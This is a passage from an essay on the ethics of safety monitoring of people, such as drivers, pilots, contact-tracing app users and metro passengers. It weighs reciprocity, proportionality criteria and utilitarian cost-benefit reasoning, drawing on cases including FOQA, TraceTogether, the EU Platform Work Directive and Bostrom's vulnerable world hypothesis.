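Giving monitored people reasons and a voice meets the requirement of public justification, though Childress and colleagues asked mainly for reasons. Upshur's transparency principle is more demanding. According to NCCHPP, it gives all legitimate stakeholders equal input and involves checking whether one group dominated the decision. Equal input could mean that drivers' representatives see the evidence before the firm signs a contract, propose alternatives such as fewer night runs, and get a written answer. It can't mean a veto for every driver, because then no fleet would be able to install monitoring.

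Passers-by can't attend a meeting about every camera, so elected bodies have to represent them, and those bodies need the evidence too. People can learn from a sign on a lamp post that cameras are in use, but seeing it doesn't explain why or give them a say in the decision.

Redress matters most when nobody is at fault, because someone who sues over a mistake usually has to prove negligence. A vendor can often reply that its system worked as designed, as one did after armed police handcuffed the Baltimore County pupil. Vaccines also seriously harm a few children even when everyone handles them correctly, and since the 1980s the United States has compensated those children from a small tax on each dose. The idea is that everyone who gains from the programme should help the few it injures. School districts could fund redress for false weapon alerts in the same way, with a levy on each camera.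 An apology, a corrected record and counselling would often matter more to the child than the money.

The claim to a share of the gains is the least familiar, and how an employer pays it matters. A haulier that gave bonuses to drivers with few fatigue alerts would reward luck, easy routes and covering the sensor. It would be fairer to spend part of the haulier's insurance savings on paid rest breaks for every monitored driver, which would also reduce fatigue.

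### How pilots got protection for their recordings

US aviation has honoured one of these claims, protection against other uses of the data, for more than two decades. Its flight-data programmes need little or no AI. Airlines collect digital recordings from routine flights and look for patterns that could lead to an accident, such as planes descending too fast near a particular airport.

The same recordings could show that a particular pilot broke a rule. AVweb's *FOQA* (short for Flight Operational Quality Assurance, the programmes' official title) describes resistance based on fears of punishment by the regulator, release of the recordings under freedom of information law, and their use in civil lawsuits. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had started a voluntary trial in 1995. Its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) records that airlines and pilots'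 associations strongly supported the programmes but would not continue without legal protection.

Since October 2001, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Programs* has barred the regulator from using data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". An earlier draft would have let the regulator use the data for "remedial" enforcement, but the final rule dropped that option.

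The airline has obligations in return. It needs an approved plan that sets out what it collects and how it will correct the problems it finds. It must report those corrections to the regulator and supply combined statistics from many flights, but it keeps the recordings of individual flights. The regulator can withdraw approval if the airline ignores a danger that the data reveal, lets a pattern of violations continue after a warning, or breaks the rules wilfully. Even then, the FAA explains, only data recorded after the withdrawal lose protection, so pilots keep the protection they were promised for earlier flights.

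A flight recording shows that a plane came in too fast, but not why. The crew may have misheard an instruction, been tired, or found the approach procedure confusing, and the airline needs to know which. Pilots who expect a penalty have a strong reason to say as little as possible, so they can be more honest about a mistake if they are protected from punishment and expect a conversation about training instead.

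The regulator also gave up less than it seems. Without protection, many airlines would not have made these recordings, so the regulator would never have discovered most of the violations it agreed not to punish. The argument is weaker for data that airlines must record by law, which are protected only if the airline includes them in an approved programme.

The exception for deliberate acts also fits reciprocity, because the people who are monitored have duties too. Someone in quarantine owes it to others to stay at home, and a pilot owes it to passengers not to break rules on purpose.

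This protection is limited because the regulation restrains only the regulator. It does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot or a court from ordering disclosure in a private lawsuit. Many airlines have closed the first gap through agreements with their unions, under which only a "gatekeeper", typically a pilot whom the union trusts, can connect a recording with a name. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information* (2003) protects what airlines submit from public release, and the U.S. Code also limits disclosure. The bargain has lasted, and in January 2026 the regulator proposed to keep collecting the data, according to PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026).

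A haulier could copy much of this. It could promise not to discipline drivers for fatigue events, except for deliberate acts such as covering the sensor, and let a drivers' representative hold the names. It would still have to take a dangerously tired driver off the road that night, but it could pay the driver for the rest of the shift.

Few hauliers will feel much pressure to do so. Pilots won protection because they could refuse to take part and the regulator wanted their data. An agency driver who refuses the camera usually loses the work. If reciprocity depended only on bargaining, the people with the least power would get the least in return, which is a good reason to treat it as a duty.

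### TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app with little or no AI, in March 2020. Phones exchanged codes by Bluetooth, as with the NHS app, but users who tested positive passed their logs to the health ministry. In June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the government's digital projects, promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. By early January 2021, nearly four in five residents were using the app or a small token that did the same job.

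On 4 January a junior home affairs minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under their existing general powers. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not thought of those powers when he made his promise, and that the police had used the data once, in a murder case. In February Parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison.

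The new law is defensible by itself. Many people would accept that detectives may read a contact log to catch a murderer, and the government would have done nothing wrong if it had offered those terms in March 2020. But millions of people had already handed over their data on different terms. The law gave new users an honest choice, while for earlier users it only reduced the harm of a broken promise.

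If Balakrishnan's explanation is true, the case is more worrying, because a general police power overrode the promise automatically, without anyone needing to act in bad faith. An employer's promise about cab video has the same weakness, since a court can order the employer to hand it over. Organisations that can't guarantee secrecy should say so, and should delete data they don't need.

Australia handled this better. When it launched its COVIDSafe app in April 2020, it banned using the data for anything other than contact tracing. Within weeks, Parliament made most other uses, including police investigations, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But keeping promises about how data will be used does not justify collecting data that help nobody, and COVIDSafe was nearly useless. In 2022 the health minister said that the app had cost about A$21 million and found only two infected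 people whom human tracers had missed.

### The Platform Work Directive

The most detailed attempt to write these claims into law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, and deals with automated management in general, including safety monitoring.

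| Claim | What platforms must do |
|---|---|
| Reasons and a voice | Explain each system in writing by the first working day. Consult workers' representatives before major changes, and pay for their expert if the platform has more than 250 workers in the country. |
| Protection against other uses | Collect no data while a person is neither working nor offering to work. Never process private conversations or emotional states, or predict who will join a union. |
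| Redress for errors | Have a human being take any decision to suspend or dismiss. Give written reasons by the day it takes effect, answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a wrongful decision or pay compensation. |
| A share of the safety gains | Nothing |

The directive's ban on processing emotional states is stricter than the AI Act's because it has no exception for safety. A taxi platform could not monitor drivers for rage, even to prevent crashes. Whether it could monitor them for drowsiness is less clear. The AI Act does not treat drowsiness as an emotion, but the directive also forbids platforms to infer a person's state of health, and a driver could argue that this covers drowsiness.

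Human review must involve more than clicking "approve", so the European Union requires reviewers to have the training and authority to override the system, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. The deadlines are less satisfactory. A platform must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, but has two weeks from the worker's request for review to respond. A courier who takes five days to request a review may therefore get the answer on day 19, five days after the deadline for correction. That is a long time to go without income, as it would be for a driver appealing against an automatic block.

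Wrongful suspensions are probably common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, a campaign group. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all workers surveyed, were later cleared. A campaign group's survey in one American state is weak evidence about Europe, but even a much lower rate would affect many of the EU's 43 million platform workers. The group also interviewed drivers in other countries, who said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

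Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four did so. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

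The Czech Republic expects its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. Germany is further behind. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the country had published no draft by late September, and Simet and Bacciarelli still counted it among eight countries without one on 1 December. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that unions have warned that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws.

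The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies. Until Germany passes a law, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss the deadline, as it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. Meanwhile, older data law gives workers some protection. In August the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

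The directive covers only digital labour platforms, so hauliers' own drivers and warehouse staff get nothing from it. There is no obvious moral reason for the difference, since a fatigue camera intrudes just as much on a driver with an ordinary employment contract as on one who works for a platform.

### Do employers and the police really owe anything more?

Employers might reply that wages already compensate workers for monitoring. Economists since Adam Smith have argued that unpleasant jobs have to pay more to attract people. If a firm advertises the cameras and pays a premium, and drivers could easily work elsewhere, the firm has largely met their claim to a share of the gains. But most cameras are installed after the driver is hired, so the driver agreed to a wage for a job without one. An employer who relies on this argument should be able to show that it raised wages when it installed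 the cameras.

Wages also can't satisfy the other claims. Extra pay doesn't tell a driver why the camera is there or correct a false entry in a file. Airline pilots earn far more than lorry drivers, and they still insisted on protection for their recordings. Monitored pupils and passers-by receive no wage.

A better objection is that monitoring also makes the monitored people safer. An alarm that wakes a driver in time may save the driver's life. This reduces what the employer owes, but by less than it might seem. At the collision rate in Hickman and Hanowski's trial, a long-distance driver has about one collision every three and a half years. If fatigue alarms prevent 6% to 10% of collisions, as the rough estimate from the Australian and American figures suggests, each driver avoids one every 36 to 60 years, or about one in a career. A firm with 1,000 lorries avoids 17 to 28 a year.

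The employer owes more for the record sent to the manager than for the alarm. The alarm mainly helps the driver, while the record also helps the firm and other road users, and it exposes the driver to discipline. Similarly, people quarantined in Toronto benefited from a shorter outbreak, but nobody treated that benefit as a substitute for help with groceries.

The objection about passers-by is right about money. London's police scan too many people, and affect each of them too little, for individual payments to make sense. A penny for each of the 3.5 million faces scanned in 2025 would come to only £35,000, but the police would have to identify everyone to pay them, which would intrude on them far more than the scan did.

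Passers-by can still get something in return as a group. The police can delete faces that don't match, publish their results, and accept legal limits on who goes on a watchlist. These measures cost little per person and protect everyone who walks past. Redress is owed to the few who suffer a real loss, such as Shaun Thompson, whom officers threatened with arrest after a false match. There are few enough of them to compensate properly. If the Metropolitan Police had paid £1,000 for every false alert in 2025, including those that led to no stop, it would have paid £12,000 in total.

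## Judging monitoring by total welfare

Utilitarians do not accept that people are owed compensation just because an alert wrongly flagged them. They hold that the right choice is the one expected to do the most good from now on. They would pay a wrongly flagged person only if paying left people better off in total, perhaps because it kept the public's trust. This total-welfare reasoning is the main rival to the proportionality criteria. It is simpler, and governments already use a version of it to decide which safety rules are worth having.

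### The method and the case for it

Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, explain how a utilitarian would decide about lockdowns and scarce ventilators. The expected value of an option is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. The decision-maker adds up everyone's gains and losses, gives a stranger's the same weight as a friend's, and takes the option with the highest total. For safety monitoring, the sum looks roughly like this:

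expected net benefit = harm prevented − intrusion − harm from errors − running costs

The harm prevented is the number of deaths and injuries avoided, multiplied by how bad each would have been. The intrusion is the number of people monitored, multiplied by what each of them loses. A firm has to subtract the intrusion from the harm prevented for every option, including shorter shifts and doing nothing, so a camera that does more good than harm can still be the wrong choice if another option does better.

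Savulescu and colleagues argue that when a society passes over the option with the highest total welfare, some people suffer or die who need not have, and that the society should know this before it chooses. They do not claim that total welfare is all that matters.

Adding up everyone's welfare also corrects for people's tendency to feel more for one named victim than for many anonymous ones. A rested driver can complain to a newspaper if a fatigue monitor wrongly stops the lorry from starting. A family may never learn that an alarm saved them from a sleeping driver, but their lives count just as much in the sum.

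The case also makes a more controversial assumption, that causing harm is no worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, an employer who turns down a system that would have saved a life is as responsible for the death as one whose system kills somebody. Many people reject this assumption, and it matters a lot here because it removes any presumption against watching people, such as Macnish's.

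Regulators convert gains and losses into money. They value safety by what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes. The department also values travel time in its *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, so an analyst could price the hours drivers lose when a system blocks them by mistake, but there is no comparable official price for privacy.

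Cost-benefit analysis is only a rough version of utilitarianism. Savulescu and colleagues count years of life and their quality, so in their view saving a 20-year-old usually does more good than saving an 80-year-old. The transport department uses the same value for every death. Another American agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, proposed in 2023 to value a child's life at twice an adult's. The economist W. Kip Viscusi told the commission that its approach had "no sound rationale". In a February 2026 notice, it went back to one value for all ages.

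### A fleet of 10,000 drivers

As an illustration, suppose a fleet has 10,000 drivers, its crashes kill two people a year, and cab cameras would cut those deaths by a fifth. The cameras would then prevent 0.4 deaths a year. If each prevented death is valued at $14.2 million, the benefit is $5.68 million a year, or $568 per driver. If the cameras cost nothing to run, they raise total welfare as long as the average driver's harm from being watched is valued at less than $568 a year, or about $11 a week.

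If the equipment costs $300 per driver per year, the threshold falls to $268, or about $5 a week. By this estimate, the cameras increase total welfare only if everything a driver dislikes about them, including the false alarms, amounts to less than that. The estimate leaves out injuries and wrecked lorries, and counting them would raise the threshold.

The verdict depends heavily on how well the cameras work:

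| Cut in deaths | Benefit per driver per year | After $300 of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $170 | −$130 |
| 10% | $284 | −$16 |
| 20% | $568 | $268 |
| 50% | $1,420 | $1,120 |
| 73% | $2,073 | $1,773 |

The 6% and 10% rows use the rough range that the Australian and American figures suggested for fatigue alarms. The 73% row takes Samsara's headline fall in crash rates and assumes that deaths would fall as much. If the equipment costs $300, the cameras must cut deaths by at least 10.6% to be worth having, even if no driver minds them. Managers will therefore buy the cameras if they believe the vendor's figure and reject them if they believe the 6–10% range, without having to ask drivers how much they mind being monitored.

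The benefit also depends on how dangerous the fleet was to begin with. If its crashes killed four people a year instead of two, every figure in the middle column would double.

### Putting a price on privacy

Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private, but would want $80 a month to give access to it. Both of the fleet's thresholds lie between the yearly equivalents, $60 and $960. People often want about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here they wanted sixteen times as much. They also asked for more when the researchers reminded them that the data could include health information, which a record of drowsiness arguably is. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, found a similar gap in a field experiment, where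 the order of the offers also changed people's answers.

Choosing between the $60 and the $960 means deciding who has the right to begin with. If drivers are entitled to an unwatched cab, the employer should ask what they would accept to give it up, but if the employer is entitled to film inside its own lorries, the question is what drivers would pay for privacy. So a method meant to work without rights seems to need an answer about rights before it can set the price. A utilitarian can reply that prices were only a proxy for well-being, and that being watched is equally unpleasant whichever question drivers are asked. That is true, but it doesn't give the fleet manager a figure to use.

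Researchers can avoid hypothetical questions by studying real choices. Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, used records of more than a million customers of an American car insurer. New customers could plug in a device that tracked their driving for up to six months, for a possible discount. Jin and Vasserman estimated from who accepted, and at what prices, that monitoring cost the average driver the equivalent of $93. This figure includes the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the bother of deciding, and it was lower for safer drivers.

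NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) found that drivers who opted in were 30% safer while the device was in the car. Adding the customers' gains to the insurer's extra profit and subtracting rival insurers' losses gave a net benefit of about $13 per driver per year, roughly two-thirds of it from safer driving. This is decent evidence that monitoring can raise total welfare even after counting drivers' dislike of it. But the monitoring was voluntary, so people who hated the idea could stay out. A compulsory camera would also monitor those people, and it would film their faces as well as track their cars.

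Employees put a much higher price on being watched at work. Lewis (2023), in *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, asked 2,614 current and former clients of an employment centre in Massachusetts to choose between pairs of invented jobs whose pay and conditions varied at random. On average, they treated extensive digital surveillance as equal to a 16% pay cut, which is $8,000 a year for a driver who earns $50,000. Cameras that prevented every death in the illustrative fleet would be worth only $2,840 per driver, so no cameras could pass a total-welfare test at this price.

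However, Lewis asked about monitoring more intrusive than a fatigue camera. The job description included audio, video, GPS and software that monitored conversations with colleagues, and it did not mention safety. Only about 3% of the people he emailed took part. Their answers also varied widely, so the average doesn't show that some workers hardly mind and others would probably leave.

| Estimate | Cost per driver | Verdict at a 20% cut in deaths, after equipment |
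|---|---|---|
| Winegar and Sunstein, price to keep privacy | $60 a year | Install |
| Jin and Vasserman, monitoring for up to six months | $93 | Install |
| Winegar and Sunstein, price to give privacy up | $960 a year | Do not install |
| Lewis, on a salary of $50,000 | $8,000 a year | Do not install |

Evidence also conflicts on whether the wages people demand for monitored jobs reflect how intrusive they find the monitoring. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* reports that workers tend to want more pay for monitored jobs. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova had 2,172 Dutch adults rate jobs that were identical except that a human, an AI system or both supervised health and safety. They expected the jobs with AI to be less satisfying and less meaningful, and thought them less respectful of privacy and dignity. Adding a human supervisor to the AI did not help.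 Yet the wages they considered fair were not consistently higher for jobs with AI supervision. An employer who used those wages to measure the intrusion would put it at about zero, even though the same people rated the jobs as worse.

### What the two methods share

Childress and colleagues included necessity to avoid "a purely utilitarian strategy" that accepts only effectiveness and balancing. Proportionality tests therefore share those two criteria with a total-welfare test but add necessity, least restriction, reciprocity and public justification, any of which can count against a system that would raise total welfare.

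The two methods differ less than this suggests. An employer who compares cameras only with no cameras skips the necessity test, but a utilitarian who follows the whole method compares every option. For example, if a cab camera's microphone doesn't help prevent crashes, both methods require removing it, because that reduces the intrusion without causing more crashes.

The methods come apart when the gentler measure is a little weaker. Suppose an alarm that only the driver hears would cut the fleet's deaths by 15%, and the same alarm with reports to the manager would cut them by 20%. The benefits are $426 and $568 per driver. The strict necessity test cannot choose between measures that are not equally effective. A utilitarian has a definite answer, which is to send the reports if they cost the average driver less than $142 a year. (The methods can also disagree when the gentler measure is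 equally effective but more expensive, since only the utilitarian counts money directly.)

That answer is only as accurate as the price assigned to privacy. The criteria have an advantage here, because an employer applying least restriction to two equally effective systems needs to know only which one intrudes more. People may agree more about that than about prices. The Technology Policy Institute's *Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively* reports on choice experiments in twelve countries, in which people ranked types of data in a similar order.

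Utilitarians can also value reciprocity and public justification, but mainly as means. A firm has a reason to explain its cameras if drivers who understand them resent them less and cover them less often. If hiding the cameras would work better, that reason disappears. Savulescu and colleagues avoid the worst version of this problem by rejecting hedonism, the view that only experiences are good or bad for us. Hedonism implies that state surveillance does people no harm if it is so clever that they never notice it, and they give this as an example of why hedonism is often thought too narrow. On their wider view, a hidden camera can harm a driver who never finds out. They don't say how large the harm is, and it can't be measured by surveying drivers who don't know about it.

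They would still override privacy when total welfare requires it. They wrote that a utilitarian would favour a more coercive approach to contact-tracing apps over a voluntary one if the coercive approach worked better.

### Whether lives and privacy can be weighed at all

In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis objected to the weighing itself, calling the courts' use of proportionality a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity". The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia made a similar complaint in 1988, comparing weighing unlike interests to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. If lives and privacy have no common measure, the $268 threshold is meaningless, and better surveys will not help.

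Tsakyrakis was writing about judges, and his objection applies to the balancing criterion as much as to the utilitarian sum. Anyone who uses it against total-welfare reasoning has to explain why it doesn't also defeat balancing. Law and Other Things' *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review* answers that some kinds of balancing are objectionable but proportionality doesn't require them. The legal theorist Matthias Klatt gives another answer. As Kyritsis (2025) summarises it in *Essays on Freedom and Proportionality*, Klatt thinks the formal steps of the test have to be filled in with moral arguments about how serious an infringement is and how strong the reasons for it are.

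These replies support the criteria better than they support the utilitarian. A judge can call an intrusion serious and a benefit slight, give reasons for both descriptions, and reach a decision without a common unit, but the fleet calculation needs a number. A utilitarian can point out that some drivers trade privacy for pay when they choose between jobs. But a driver who accepts a camera for an extra $1,000 has decided what that privacy is worth to them, which doesn't show what an employer may take from someone else.

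In later work, Tsakyrakis also objected to the idea that people have a provisional right to do whatever they want. Some critics of proportionality argue on this basis that nobody has a right to endanger others, so stopping them takes away nothing that needs to be outweighed. On that view, a drowsy driver's wish to keep driving should not be weighed at all. Klatt replies that balancing can give such a wish very little weight. For fatigue cameras, the two approaches would nearly always lead to the same result, and neither addresses the intrusion on drivers who are wide awake.

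### Who bears the burden

Moving a burden from one group to another can leave the total unchanged. An intrusion costs $500,000 whether 10,000 drivers each lose $50 or 1,000 agency drivers each lose $500. The philosopher John Rawls complained in 1971 that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by letting one person's gain make up for another's loss, as if both belonged to the same life.

Savulescu and colleagues suggest avoiding this in practice by adding up only comparable goods, such as lives, or life extensions of at least a year. This resembles limited aggregation. For the fleet, it would have the odd result of leaving the intrusion out of the sum, because being filmed doesn't shorten any driver's life by a year. They also see an advantage in adding up smaller harms, since the unemployment and depression that lockdowns caused should count.

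A better utilitarian reply is that concentrated burdens usually do more harm in total. Losing a fifth $100 hurts more than losing the first, so ten people who lose $50 each probably suffer less in total than one person who loses $500. A calculation in dollars misses this. It would also make the agency drivers look like the cheapest people to watch, because poorer drivers have less money and so will pay less to protect their privacy. A careful utilitarian would correct for both problems, but a routine cost-benefit analysis might not.

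Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose the cameras cost each driver $100 in lost privacy. The net benefit in the fleet example is then $168 per driver whether the firm pays each driver $100 or nothing, because a payment only transfers money. Reciprocity requires the firm to give drivers something back. A utilitarian would not object to that, and would mildly favour paying if drivers need the money more than shareholders do.

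### Who supplies the numbers

Vendors and employers produce many of the figures on benefits, and hardly anyone measures the intrusion in a particular fleet. Even forecasts made without vendors can be badly wrong. The US government expected electronic logging devices to prevent 26 deaths a year, a benefit worth about $369 million at today's value, but crashes at small firms did not fall.

Savulescu and colleagues want the models behind a decision to be public and peer reviewed, and policy to change when the evidence does. That would help, but even with open models, a large claim can change the expected value when it is probably false. Suppose the fleet manager thinks there is a 90% chance that cameras cut deaths by 6%, and a 10% chance that the 73% figure is right. The expected cut is 12.7%, which turns a loss of $130 per driver into a gain of $61, before counting any intrusion. A vendor could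 pass this test by making a bigger claim. Someone applying the criteria could insist on weighing the probable benefit, which is still 6%.

A utilitarian can answer many of these objections by counting the harms that were left out, since fear, lost trust and the risk of abuse are all bad for people. There is some evidence for including fear. In *Workplace Monitoring*, Hayes, Northup and Richardson (2025) report a survey of nearly 38,000 workers in 34 markets, in which almost a third said that their employers constantly watched them. These workers also reported more stress and lower productivity, though managers may watch some workers more closely because they were already struggling. Savulescu and colleagues say that decision-makers should consider the risk of abuse before they put a principle into practice.

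This answer is right in principle, but it makes the result much less precise. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone misuses the fleet's footage in a way that costs the average driver $5,000. That adds $50 to the burden, and the cameras may still pass. A 10% chance adds $500, and they fail. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so a manager who wants the cameras can choose the lower one.

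Some utilitarians would therefore tell the manager not to do the sum at all. Rule utilitarians choose the rules that have the best consequences and then follow them. R. M. Hare, whom Savulescu and colleagues draw on, combined rules of thumb for everyday decisions with full calculation for people who have the time and the facts. A haulier could then follow necessity and least restriction as rules, while a regulator with data from many fleets worked out whether the rules did any good. On this view the criteria are worth keeping only as long as they raise total welfare, which gives them less authority than Childress and colleagues had in mind.

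## Cases in which the criteria and total welfare disagree

If the criteria were only a practical way to raise total welfare, someone who knew how much total welfare each option would produce would have no reason to follow them. Real cases are a poor test of whether the criteria are more than that, because people can always dispute the welfare estimates. In a hypothetical case, the welfare totals are stipulated, so any remaining disagreement is about the principles.

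### Four changes to one metro system

Suppose a metro has a million regular passengers, and AI cameras at its entrances flag people who seem to be carrying a knife. Guards search everyone the cameras flag. The system prevents ten deaths a year, worth $142 million at the value the US transport department puts on a life, and no gentler measure would work as well. Being watched costs each passenger the equivalent of $2 a year. The guards make 10,000 mistaken searches, each of which costs the person searched $100. If the operator explains the system openly and compensates the people it searches by mistake, the system passes under both methods. Each of the other rows in the table changes one feature of this case.

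| Version (all figures in $ million a year) | Benefit | Intrusion | Mistaken searches | Running costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 142 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 130 |
| Mistakes fall on one minority | 142 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 130 |
| Far more intrusive, one more life saved | 156.2 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 134.2 |
| Compensation withheld | 142 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 130 |
| No lives saved, but passengers feel safer | 20 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

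In the original version, mistakes are random, so every passenger has a 1% chance of a mistaken search each year. Now suppose the cameras misread only the traditional dress of a religious minority that makes up 5% of passengers. All 10,000 mistaken searches then fall on its 50,000 members, who each have a 20% chance of one a year. The total is the same, so total-welfare reasoning ranks the two versions equally. Under the criteria, the original is better, because an unfair distribution is itself a moral harm and here the operator can avoid it.

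Spreading mistaken searches across the population seems better than concentrating them on a minority, at least when spreading them does not lower total welfare. If only the minority is searched, it bears the whole burden of a protection that everyone shares. The best defence of indifference between the two is that a mistaken search is equally bad whoever suffers it. Anyone who prefers to spread the searches should also be willing to accept a few more of them, say 10,100 instead of 10,000, and would then have to explain to 100 extra people why fairness required guards to search them.

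The more intrusive version also identifies every passenger and stores their journeys for a year. It prevents eleven deaths instead of ten, and the intrusion rises from $2 to $12 per passenger. Thomsen (2020), in *An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances*, favours judging surveillance at the margin, not on average. Judged on average, this version does very well, with $156 million of benefit for $22 million of costs and burdens. But the mild version would save ten of the eleven lives anyway, so only the eleventh can justify the extra $10 million of intrusion. The benefit of saving that life exceeds the extra intrusion by $4.2 million, so the more intrusive version is still justified at the margin.

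The strict necessity test doesn't decide between the two versions, though Kass's looser rule, which allows a slight loss of benefit, might favour the mild one. The best argument for the mild version is that the intrusion is certain, whereas no realistic trial could distinguish ten deaths a year from eleven. But if the figures are right, the intrusive version is hard to oppose. It lowers each passenger's risk of death by one in a million, which is worth $14.20 at the same valuation, while the intrusion is valued at $10. Limited aggregation also supports it, because on that view small annoyances don't count against a life.

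Next, suppose the operator could easily pay $100 to everyone it searches by mistake, but doesn't. Nobody finds out that it could have paid, so nobody complains or travels less, and the money would do the passengers no more good than it does the operator. Paying would leave total welfare unchanged, or slightly lower because of the work of processing claims, but reciprocity still requires it. If reciprocity is a condition for running the cameras, the operator may not run them, and ten people a year die because $1 million in compensation went unpaid. It is much more plausible to treat reciprocity as a debt, so that the operator may run the cameras but owes the passengers the money.

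The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong by breaking in but still owes the owner for the furniture. Donating that money to charity instead would mean giving away something owed to the owner, though a utilitarian could say that paying the owner won't bring the furniture back and that the money might do more good elsewhere. The metro operator is in much the same position as the hiker.

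Finally, suppose the cameras deter nobody and find no knives, but passengers feel safer and value that feeling at $20 each. The total is still positive, because fear is a harm and Thomsen counts relief from it among the benefits that surveillance can bring. But the system fails the effectiveness criterion, since it does not reduce the harm it is meant to reduce. The operator could say that its aim was to reduce fear, but passengers would stop feeling safe if it honestly explained that the cameras did nothing else.

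A utilitarian who accepts the useless cameras should prefer empty camera housings, which would give the same relief with no intrusion or mistaken searches and would cost almost nothing to run. Most people would object to the housings as a deception, and the same objection applies to the working cameras.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

At most eleven lives a year depend on the metro's cameras. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers surveillance that might prevent more than a billion deaths. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and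 a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and he attributes this to luck.

His argument for surveillance has five steps:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Devastation means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is the vulnerable world hypothesis.
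2. One such technology would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Some people would use it even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this "apocalyptic residual", which would be over 8,000 people today.
3. No milder measure works in general. Deterrence fails against people who don't care about punishment, secrets leak or somebody rediscovers them, and the materials may be everywhere.
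4. States would therefore have to monitor everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation.
5. Such a system would take many years to build, and the warning might be hours or days. It may have to exist before anyone knows what the danger is.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, perhaps by persuasion, would reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5% or 10%. He assumes that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is about equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude (tens, hundreds, thousands and so on). Halving the residual lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range three orders wide and 5% of a range six orders wide.

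Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, as an example of what sufficient monitoring might look like. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to a server, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and people monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

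Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1% of global output. For today's population, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks it might even save money by preventing so much ordinary crime.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people "blandly conventional". He says almost nothing else about the downsides because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

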